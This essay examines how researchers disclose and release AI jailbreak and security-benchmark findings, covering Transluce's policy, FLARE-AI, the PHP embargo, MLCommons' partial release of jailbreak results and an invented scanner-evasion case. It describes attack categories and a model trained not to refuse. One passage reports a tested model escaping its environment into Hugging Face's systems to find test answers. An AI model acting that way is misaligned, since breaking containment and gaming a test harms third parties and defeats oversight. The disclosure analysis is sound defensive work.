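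A security vulnerability is a reproducible flaw that people widely agree is undesirable, that malicious users could soon use to cause real harm, and for which a specific technical fix is feasible. Transluce includes universal jailbreaks in this category, along with severe weaknesses in safeguards against cyber or biological misuse. It generally tells the developer first and then waits no more than 60 days to publish, unless both sides agree to a longer delay and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. It may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same weakness.

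Most other faults in a model's behaviour, including deception, manipulation and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily), count as behavioural flaws. Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer notice. It considers whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether silence would help or harm the public.

An embargo protects people only if publication would help an attacker. When a chatbot tells users that their bad investments are brilliant, it harms them without any attacker being involved, and they can protect themselves as soon as they know about the problem. Researchers can therefore publish a sycophancy benchmark without an embargo, but they should embargo a set of universal jailbreaks.

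The third condition causes some difficulty with jailbreaks that nobody can fix. However dangerous they are, they do not count as security vulnerabilities, so the usual rule about telling the developer first does not apply. Transluce deals with the worst cases through an important exception near the end of its policy, which lets it withhold information that would do more harm than good, especially about open-weight models.

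Another exception lets Transluce withhold some attack prompts even from the developer, so that it can check whether a fix also stops attacks that weren't in the report. Transluce may also skip advance notice to developers that lack a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that have repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This gives developers a practical reason to offer such a policy.

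Transluce designed the policy to meet requirement 5.4 of AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum on the minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Transluce says this requires evaluators to publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they find. On that description, two evaluators with very different deadlines could both comply. The standard still has some value because developers and readers can check whether an evaluator did what it promised.

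### FLARE-AI and the proposed clearing house

A researcher whose jailbreak works on five companies' models may have to find five contacts and fill in five different forms. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper based on an audit of 12 reporting systems, found that researchers often did not know what to report or where, and that recipients rarely passed reports on to others who needed them.

FLARE-AI is also the name of an open-source tool meant to solve this problem. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes how anyone can use it to write one report about a general-purpose AI system and send it to every organisation that should see it. The version released in July 2026 was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

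One of its routes leads to VINCE, the CERT Coordination Center's system for handling software vulnerabilities. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the center's specialists review each report and arrange disclosure with the affected companies when they think it is warranted. They can also issue public notes and CVE identifiers, the standard reference numbers for vulnerabilities, so that companies using the affected tool learn about the problem.

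Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a permanent clearing house that would accept reports all year from people whose identity it had checked, and grade each report on a common scale. It would then notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. When the embargo ended, the clearing house would help the researcher publish, pay a bounty from money the developers had contributed, and release statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long they took to fix.

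The statistics could put pressure on companies where deadlines cannot. If a company left 12 severe reports unanswered for six months, customers and officials could see this without anyone publishing a prompt. In the xAI case, an independent organisation would also have had a record that the report arrived.

A coordinating organisation would face serious obstacles. Developers would have to take part voluntarily, at least at first, and those that ignore reports now may be the least willing to join. If the organisation depended on developers' money, it might find it hard to embarrass them. It would also hold working jailbreaks for many models, which would make it a target for theft. It could reduce this risk by deleting prompts after developers had fixed the problem and by storing the most dangerous replies separately or not at all.

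A plan for a Disclosure Coordination Center came before FLARE-AI. Myers describes it in *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* and quotes Longpre's warning that the framework could not remain "on paper". FLARE-AI begins to put the idea into practice, but it can do little until more developers agree to receive and answer its reports.

### How AI-found flaws strain the process

A clearing house would also need enough people to check what it receives, and software maintainers already have too few. Luta Security, Moussouris's company, notes that around 50 organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 severe vulnerabilities. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one Firefox release. In June 2026, a group including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI warned in Akrites' *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together* that AI was finding flaws faster than open-source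 maintainers could patch them.

Embargoes add to this work. Bressers (2026) explains in *Dear Open Source Developers* that maintainers who prepare a secret fix cannot use their public code repository or its automatic tests, or ask the wider community to review the change. They also have to keep track of who knows about each flaw. The widely used data transfer program curl has moved reports of low and medium severity to its public tracker, and Bressers wants other projects to do something similar.

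He admits that his predictions about the results are speculative. Somebody has to judge a flaw's severity before deciding whether to report it publicly, and if they wrongly rate a serious flaw as minor, attackers can read about it before a maintainer notices the mistake. The policy still seems sensible for clearly minor flaws, because it leaves more time for the ones that need an embargo.

#### The PHP embargo

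An embargo is harder to keep when more people find a flaw or help to fix it. If each person or company that knows about the flaw has an independent 2 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 10 percent when 5 know and about 64 percent when 50 know. But telling fewer people and companies leaves more users unprotected on the day of release.

PHP's maintainers faced this problem in October 2026.

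| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI independently report the same underlying flaw |
| 24 August | Wiz sends a further report |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempt at exploitation |
| 20 October | The flaws' CVE identifiers leak, PHP brings its release forward by a day, and Calif posts a demonstration video by mistake |
| 21 October, 07:41 UTC | Chainguard, a software distributor, ships the fix more than six hours before the planned release |
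| 21 October, later | PHP releases its patches |

In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) compares this with a flaw that Dan Kaminsky discovered in the internet's address system in 2008. Kaminsky begged other researchers not to speculate in public, and the details stayed secret for 13 days after the patches came out, until a company published them by accident. She thinks the research community is now too large for such polite requests to work. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, said his team used an AI model to find the same flaws the night a researcher mentioned that a PHP bug was coming.

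Lorenc defended shipping early, arguing that an embargo should end once there is evidence of attacks. The PHP Foundation called the early release a unilateral breach and said its team had found no working public exploit. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports Amazon's earlier observation, which partly supports Lorenc. Both sides may be right about the facts, since an attacker can try a private exploit when no public one exists.

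Lorenc's rule is reasonable if the maintainers apply it. If attackers already have the exploit, keeping a finished fix from users mostly helps the attackers. But if every distributor judges the evidence separately, the one most easily convinced sets the release date for the others. Chainguard's customers got the fix early, and everyone else had less time to prepare.

Some embargo breaches are harder to excuse. *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit* (Space Rogue, 2026) describes how a security company published its blog post about six hours early in November, before the vendor had released a patch. Space Rogue works for Semgrep, a security company that had kept the same embargo.

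#### OpenAI's five stages

On the day PHP released its patches, OpenAI proposed a process for critical flaws in widely used software. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes its five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and prepare a fix. They also use AI models to look for ways around the fix and for related flaws.
2. Organisations that need time to protect others get a head start. A distributor might adapt the fix to an older version, for example, while a security company writes firewall rules.
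3. The group brings in government agencies.
4. Once the fix and the disclosure plan are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the release, the group publishes guidance and helps people install the patch.

Organisations would get early access based on their role in protecting others, how much time they need and whether they can keep a secret. Each would receive only the information it needs to do its job, and maintainers would make the final decision. The group would reconsider the timetable if the flaw leaked, attackers exploited it, a public patch revealed it, or slow progress on the fix put users at greater risk.

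Telling people in stages is better than telling 50 companies on the first day, because most of the companies don't learn of the flaw, and so can't leak it, until near the end. The first stage also addresses the danger that a patch stops only the original exploit. But OpenAI does not set the length of the embargo, and asks maintainers and researchers how to balance early notice against the risk of a leak. The PHP embargo broke down over these questions. The plan is also designed for rare, severe flaws, but OpenAI itself expects such findings to increase sharply.

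#### Human coordination

In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (2026), Emily Fox of Red Hat argues that disclosure still needs a process based on people and trust, however fast AI finds and exploits flaws. MuyLinux's Spanish article *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026) explains why in more detail. Experts still have to confirm each finding, judge its real effects, write a reliable fix and advise the people who run the software.

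Valsorda agrees that the hard part is now deciding which findings are real and fixing them quickly. He disagrees about the value of outsiders' reports. He thinks a maintainer learns about as much from sorting an AI model's output as from sorting a security inbox, but he makes an exception for reporters the maintainer already trusts. Fox's and Valsorda's positions are therefore closer than they first appear, since both depend on trust between particular people. The two disagree more about embargoes, which Valsorda thinks matter much less than they used to.

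The PHP case supports parts of both views. Three groups found the same underlying flaw within two weeks, which suggests that it would not have stayed secret for long. Yet the maintainers needed ten weeks to repair a central part of the language without breaking other people's programs, and users would have been worse off if Calif had published its exploit on the first day.

Benchmark authors can add to maintainers' backlog of reports or help reduce it. Someone who runs an AI agent on a hundred open-source projects might find 300 apparent flaws in a weekend. Sending them all to the maintainers would count as prior notice, but it would leave volunteers to do most of the checking and patching. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a better arrangement, in which security engineers review the AI's findings before maintainers see them, then help write the patches. A smaller research group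 can at least reproduce each flaw, combine reports with the same cause and send the most serious ones first. If the group can't check 300 findings before its paper is due, the maintainers probably can't either, so the embargo should give them more time.

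## Release between full publication and secrecy

After warning developers, a benchmark author still has to decide what to release to everyone else. The author can publish a few redacted examples, release the rest later, give copies to approved people, or keep the test private and publish only the scores. An independent auditor can then check the withheld material.

### Who gains and who loses

| Form of release | Attackers it hinders | Defenders it excludes | Who decides |
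|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted examples | Those who can't rebuild the missing part | Those who need exact inputs to test or train a tool | The author |
| Delayed release | Anyone who doesn't already have the material, until the release date | Anyone the author hasn't told privately, until the same date | The author, often after talks with the developer |
| Gated access | Those who can't pass the check or get a copy from someone who has | People without a recognised employer, or in too much of a hurry to apply | Whoever holds the material |
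| Private test, public scores | Those who want to copy the attacks, but not those looking for the weakest system | Developers who want to see what failed, and researchers who want to check the test | The organisation that runs the test |
| Independent audit | None by itself, but it makes secrecy easier to justify | None by itself, but outsiders have to trust the auditor | Usually the benchmark's owner, who picks the auditor |

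A delay helps only if somebody uses the time, for instance to build a filter.

Using a private test on a hosted model also reveals the prompts to the company that runs the model, which can record them. The tester can ask the company to delete its records, but usually can't check that it has.

Organisations often combine several of these forms. MLCommons' AILuminate safety benchmark has over 24,000 prompts per language, split between a public practice set and a private official set. Anyone can download a sample of 1,200 practice prompts. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes two further levels of practice for developers. One uses the practice prompts and an open-source judge. The other uses the private judge and about half of the full prompt set, and developers may use those results internally but not publish them under the MLCommons name. A developer can therefore find many of its model's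 weaknesses before the official test.

### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

In October 2026 MLCommons similarly published some of its work on jailbreaks and withheld some, giving unusually detailed reasons for what it held back. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* measures how much known jailbreaks weaken a model's safeguards. MLCommons tested eight open-weight systems, chosen mainly by how often people had downloaded them in the previous month. Using open-weight systems let it control who kept records of the prompts and avoid hosted services whose terms might forbid such tests.

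The test starts with 264 plainly worded harmful requests from AILuminate's public practice set, 24 for each of 11 hazards, such as violent crime, hate and violations of privacy. MLCommons sent each request to every system unchanged, then sent it again after rewriting it with jailbreak techniques from published research and other outside sources. A judge made up of several language models classified replies as safe or unsafe. MLCommons ran twelve attacks but dropped one from the results because of a problem with the judge.

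Unsafe responses rose from 11.08 percent without attacks to 18.65 percent under attack, a 7.57-point difference that MLCommons calls the Resilience Gap. The three smaller systems had a mean gap of about 21 points, so if each system counts equally, the five larger ones must have averaged roughly zero. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. MLCommons doesn't know whether these models detected the attacks, failed to interpret the rewritten requests, or gave replies that the judge misclassified.

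This is how MLCommons divided the material:

| Material | Published | Kept for authorised reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Each system's grade and overall gap; results by hazard and by attack category, pooled across systems | Each system's results by hazard and by attack category |
| Attacks | The categories of attack, and how MLCommons chose and tested them | The specific attacks, which request each was applied to, the finished prompts and the code |
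| Judging | The stages, the scoring rubric, the rules for what counts as unsafe and the judge's error rates | The models that make up the judge, their instructions, and the thresholds and rules for combining their verdicts |
| Records | Summary figures only | All prompts, replies, human labels and scores |

An attacker who reads the public report learns, for example, that role-play and template attacks produced unsafe replies 35.7 percent of the time, while encoding tricks and several other categories stayed below 15 percent. This might save a beginner some time, but role-play is among the best-known ways to jailbreak a model. The report leaves out the wording of the attacks, which a beginner would need most.

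#### Irreversible decisions and the worst realistic harm

MLCommons treated every decision to publish as irreversible, because nobody can recall a result once others have copied it. An author who withholds too much can still release more later, which is a good reason for caution when the author expects to know more soon. But waiting deprives companies of results they could use now to choose between these models.

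MLCommons also judged each release by the worst harm it could realistically cause rather than the typical harm. For each hazard, it considered how severe, widespread and reversible the harm could be, whether the content has any lawful purpose, how sophisticated the likely attackers are, and whether they lack information or materials. A jailbreak that makes a model explain how to build a weapon may attract the same mostly harmless readers as one that makes it write insults, but the most dangerous of those readers could use the explanation to kill people.

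One gap in this approach is that the worst possible outcome may be equally likely whether or not the author publishes. MLCommons partly addresses this by asking what attackers lack. If they already have the instructions for a weapon but can't get the ingredients, a better jailbreak adds little. An author still has to estimate how much publishing would add to what attackers can already do, and the word "realistic" leaves a lot of room for judgment.

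MLCommons plans to publish different amounts of detail about two hazards that received equally close scrutiny. It expects never to publish anything more detailed than pooled results for indiscriminate weapons, because the worst outcomes are catastrophic and attackers are limited by the specialised knowledge they lack. Although child sexual exploitation content has no lawful purpose, MLCommons expects to publish results for each system in future, because child-safety experts advised that these would help organisations that respond to such abuse.

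#### Why MLCommons withheld each system's hazard results

The immediate reason for withholding these results was accuracy. At a member organisation's suggestion, MLCommons had adopted a rule that it would publish such sensitive figures only with margins of error, which version 1.0 could not provide.

One problem is that each system answered only 24 plain requests per hazard. If one of the 24 answers is unsafe, the measured rate is 4 percent, but the true rate could easily be from about 0.1 to 21 percent. Across all eight systems, the baseline of 1.56 percent for violent crimes comes from three unsafe answers out of 192. The attacks produced many more answers, but only to variations on the same 24 requests.

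The judge was also unreliable, passing 16.4 percent of unsafe responses and flagging 37.9 percent of safe ones. It gave only yes-or-no verdicts, with no measure of confidence, so MLCommons could have calculated a margin of error for the small sample but not for the judge's mistakes. Publishing a ranking of models that help with weapons could therefore have sent attackers to the wrong model and customers away from a safe one.

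Some organizations publish test results for named models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI testing company Gray Swan, scores 54 models on attacks that seek help with chemical and biological weapons. In November 2026, it listed a 5.7 percent chance of breaking Google's Gemini 4 Neon in one attempt at chemical misuse, and a 1.4 percent chance for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also names the models whose safeguards broke.

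Publishing scores with the systems' names puts pressure on developers, who can strengthen a hosted model's safeguards within days. It also shows attackers which models are easiest to misuse. The trade-off is worse for open-weight models, which developers can't recall after release, and all eight of MLCommons' systems were open-weight. But a determined attacker could download all eight and compare them without the scores. For most hazards, inaccuracy therefore seems a stronger reason than security to withhold the scores, and that reason should lapse once MLCommons has a better judge and more requests.

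### Other authors' choices

For *ADVERSA*, independent researcher Harry Owiredu-Ashley (2026) released the tools that made his successful prompts but withheld the prompts and the descriptions of two of the five objectives. He argued that exact templates could help attackers "without commensurate research benefit". Researchers can ask him for the full material. The study used one language model to attack three others in conversations of up to ten rounds, and four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak. Owiredu-Ashley didn't notify the developers because he considered the general techniques well known.

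These reasons are hard to reconcile. If the techniques are so familiar that the developers would learn nothing, the prompts probably wouldn't help attackers much. If the exact wording matters a lot, the developers would have wanted to see it.

His release also included the attacking model, which he had trained not to refuse. Releasing the model could matter more than releasing four prompts, because it can write new ones. Owiredu-Ashley reports that GPT-4 refused about 85 percent of requests to write attacks. Attackers face the same obstacle, and his model removes it. A beginner probably could not build a similar model, but a skilled attacker could, since the training took about ten hours on a single high-end chip and drew largely on public benchmarks.

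Hong, Wu and colleagues took the opposite approach in *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*. They describe JailbreakDB, an open collection of 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources and over a million harmless ones. They wanted to combine scattered collections and give researchers a common basis for comparing results.

JailbreakDB helps attackers mostly by sorting prompts, because others had already released the prompts themselves. Its labels show which prompts use an evasion technique, so an attacker can discard the plain requests. A companion data set may be more useful to attackers, because it records how well 20 attacks worked against 11 models and nine defences.

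The same records help researchers check results. Hong and colleagues gave one automated judge the saved outputs of a single attack twice, once with the original harmful request and once with the disguised version. The share it labeled harmful differed by 71 to 87 percentage points. Others can repeat the comparison on the published outputs without attacking a model again.

In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Animesh Shaw (2026) released a test harness (the software that runs and scores a test) for prompt injection against AI agents. To avoid "premature exposure", he held back the attacks and the result of each scenario until the final version of the paper is public. But the delay depends on a publisher's timetable, and no developer has a fix to finish in the meantime. Every attack runs against invented email accounts and databases. The attacks might also work against real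 ones, but if so, they will work just as well on the day of publication.

Mozilla's 0DIN programme publishes reports of weaknesses in AI models in two tiers. As Thal (2026) explains in *Public Disclosures Corpus on Hugging Face and Mozilla Data Collective*, most records give only the type of weakness, the affected model, the finder's name and a summary of the risk. A small set that 0DIN has approved for full release also contains the prompts, the model's replies and patterns for detecting the attack. Some records include versions of the prompt for particular industries, such as medicine or finance. A hospital could use these to test its chatbot, but an attacker could also use them to fool it.

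This differs from gated access because 0DIN vets the record rather than the reader. Once it approves a record, anyone can download the prompt under a licence that allows copying. An unaffiliated researcher therefore gets the same material as a large company, but neither gets the prompts that 0DIN considers too dangerous.

Another possible approach is to treat tools and unpublished exploits differently. One independent developer of a benchmark of deliberately vulnerable, AI-generated websites argues that it is mostly best to publish security tools, but not unknown flaws or the code that exploits them. This rule works well for synthetic websites, which have no users to harm. It works less well for a tool that produces exploits or jailbreaks, such as Owiredu-Ashley's attacking model, because anyone who has the tool can soon produce them.

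### Objections to restricted release

#### Gates favour established institutions

Checking that somebody works at a university is much easier than checking that they mean well. Owiredu-Ashley and Shaw both work independently, and an access rule that required a well-known employer could have excluded either of them. Owiredu-Ashley himself offers summaries of his two hidden objectives only to "verified AI safety researchers", and does not say how anyone would qualify.

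MLCommons faces a related difficulty, because the institutions closest to it have an interest in the results. MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme in February backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm, and two of the eight systems in the jailbreak benchmark are Google's. So far, the only outside check it has reported on the withheld material is a member organisation's review of the attack implementations. Nothing suggests this review was biased, but a reviewer with no connection to MLCommons or the tested companies would be more convincing.

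Gatekeepers can reduce this bias by judging applicants on their previous work, answering within a fixed time, allowing appeals and publishing how many people they reject. A researcher without credentials could also submit a tool for testing and receive its score. Nobody seems to have counted how many honest researchers are denied access to security data sets or never apply.

Access restrictions can also shut out defenders in an emergency. In July 2026, attackers broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data sets. iTnews' *OpenAI models running benchmark breached AI platform Hugging Face* reports that the safeguards on commercial AI models led analysts to switch to a Chinese one. These safeguards restricted models rather than a benchmark, but whoever controls access to either has to distinguish attackers from defenders who ask for the same thing.

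#### Approved copies can leak

Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that OpenAI was running a security benchmark on an unreleased model with its safeguards off. The model broke out of its test environment and into Hugging Face's systems to cheat by looking for the test answers. A benchmark's owner therefore has to worry about theft, possibly by the model being tested, as well as dishonest recipients.

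The owner can trace leaks by giving every recipient a slightly different copy. If ten of the prompts each have two harmless wordings, there are 1,024 combinations, enough to identify each recipient. This discourages people from passing on their copy, but it can't recover a leaked copy, and a careful leaker could reword the prompts to avoid being traced.

Instead of handing out copies, the organisation that holds the test can run researchers' detectors itself and return the scores, which is safer. It should report only totals, because a verdict on every item would help an attacker work out what a detector misses. But somebody has to pay for the computers and staff, and researchers can't examine the failures.

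#### A usage agreement won't stop a determined attacker

Suppose 200 people apply for access to a set of working jailbreaks, and ten of them are attackers. A check that catches 90 percent of attackers and wrongly rejects 20 percent of honest applicants will admit one attacker and 152 honest people, and turn away 38 honest people. If the admitted attacker posts the set online, the check will have excluded those 38 without keeping the jailbreaks from other attackers.

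A usage agreement does little to stop this attacker, who can sign it under a false name or from a country where nobody will enforce it. But if the attacker keeps the set private, the gate has still cut the number of attackers who hold it from ten to one. The agreement also discourages honest people from sharing carelessly, which may be a more common cause of leaks than deliberate theft. There seem to be no figures on how often either happens, so owners of the most dangerous sets should assume that a copy will eventually escape.

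#### Withheld evidence is harder to challenge

Shaw's audit of an earlier prompt-injection test found serious errors that had gone unnoticed. In 39 of the test's 43 attack scenarios, the planted instructions never reached the agent. The test also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if the user had asked it to. In 258 runs of his own, Shaw measured an attack success rate of 21.7 percent under this rule and 1.2 percent under a correct one. One model's reported rate of 62.8 percent fell to zero.

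The earlier test had saved only overall percentages, which looked plausible. Shaw found the errors by reading the code alongside the data. Such errors also occur outside security. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that Sanmi Koyejo and Sang Truong examined thousands of benchmarks and found that as many as one in twenty were invalid.

The judge can't have made the errors described above at the same rates throughout MLCommons' benchmark. If it had, and a share u of the responses was truly unsafe, it would have called 0.836u + 0.379(1 − u) of them unsafe, which is never below 37.9 percent. MLCommons reported 11.08 and 18.65 percent, so the judge must have raised far fewer false alarms in the benchmark than on the labelled sample that MLCommons used to measure its error rates. Perhaps the benchmark contained more plain refusals, which are easy to judge. A reviewer with the full records could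 check this quickly, but readers of the public report can't.

MLCommons answers the general objection by keeping complete records and saying that verification should rest on independent review, not on a developer's word. This is a good answer if the reviews happen and reviewers can publish their criticisms. Other testers can also run their own attacks on the same models, as Gray Swan and FAR.AI do, although a different result may only mean that the attacks differed.

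Authors who delay releasing their scenarios can still prove that they haven't altered them since publishing the paper. Shaw's harness records a cryptographic hash of each set of scenarios, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. If an author publishes the hash with the paper and the file a year later, readers can confirm that it is the same file, though they can't judge the quality of the attacks until they have it.

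### An invented case: code that misleads a scanner

Lena, a doctoral student, has 600 functions with flaws that programmers fixed long ago. A code scanner catches all of them. She has also written a program that rewrites code in six ways without removing the flaw, and the scanner misses 240 of the 600 after they are rewritten. Thousands of companies rely on this scanner, and anyone can download it for free.

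Lena first considers the worst realistic use of her work, in which somebody slips a flaw into a widely used library and disguises it so the scanner misses it. The original functions would not help an attacker do this, but the 240 disguised ones would show what to imitate. The rewriting program is the most dangerous part, because it could disguise flaws Lena has never seen. She can't look up the severity, because the rating system Ferreira describes covers jailbreaks of AI models, not blind spots in scanners.

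She then tests which methods attackers could find without her help. She gives three colleagues who haven't seen her work the scanner, an AI coding agent and a week. All three find the same two of the six methods within a day, and none of them finds the other four. Keeping the two easy methods secret would therefore protect almost nobody.

Next, Lena sends the scanner's maker 120 of the 240 disguised functions and keeps the rest. She also tries all 240 on two rival scanners, finds that one misses 90, and warns its maker too. Two months later, the first maker's update catches 114 of the 120 functions she sent but only 66 of the 120 she kept. The maker has mostly learned to recognise her examples. She gives the maker the rewriting program under an agreement, and a month later a new version of the scanner catches 110 of 120 fresh examples. The rival reaches a similar level.

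Before publishing, Lena asks two other colleagues to read a draft that describes all six methods in general terms. They use an AI agent to rebuild three of the four harder methods in an afternoon. Leaving out the code would give users little protection, so she withholds the descriptions of all four harder methods until most users have installed the update.

| Material | Who gets it | When |
|---|---|---|
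| The 600 original functions, the scoring code and the miss rates | Everyone | With the paper |
| The two easy methods, with examples | Everyone | With the paper |
| Descriptions of the four harder methods | Referees at once, then everyone | Three months after the update |
| The remaining disguised functions | Referees, scanner makers and approved researchers | On request |
| The rewriting program | The two makers that needed it for their fixes | Lena's laboratory reviews this after a year |

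Lena shouldn't decide on the requests alone, because she will graduate and may stop answering her email, and because she benefits when people use her benchmark. Her laboratory and an outside security expert agree to answer every request within two weeks and to explain any refusal. Anyone they turn away can still submit a scanner and get its overall score. Lena also publishes a hash of the withheld functions, so that when she later releases them, others can check that they are the ones she tested.

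If an equally good rewriting program had already been public, she could have released hers, because withholding it would mainly have inconvenienced honest researchers. If some of the 600 flaws had still been present in software in use, she would have had to withhold those functions until each flaw had a fix. And if the scanner's maker had ignored her, she could still have published the miss rates at the deadline and told companies which kinds of code a person should check, without giving anyone the program.

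A year after publication, Lena's laboratory tests the scanners again. They now catch 99 percent of newly disguised functions, and nearly all users have updated, so the laboratory releases the remaining functions and the program. If the scanners had still missed one in ten, the laboratory would have withheld the program and set a date for another test.
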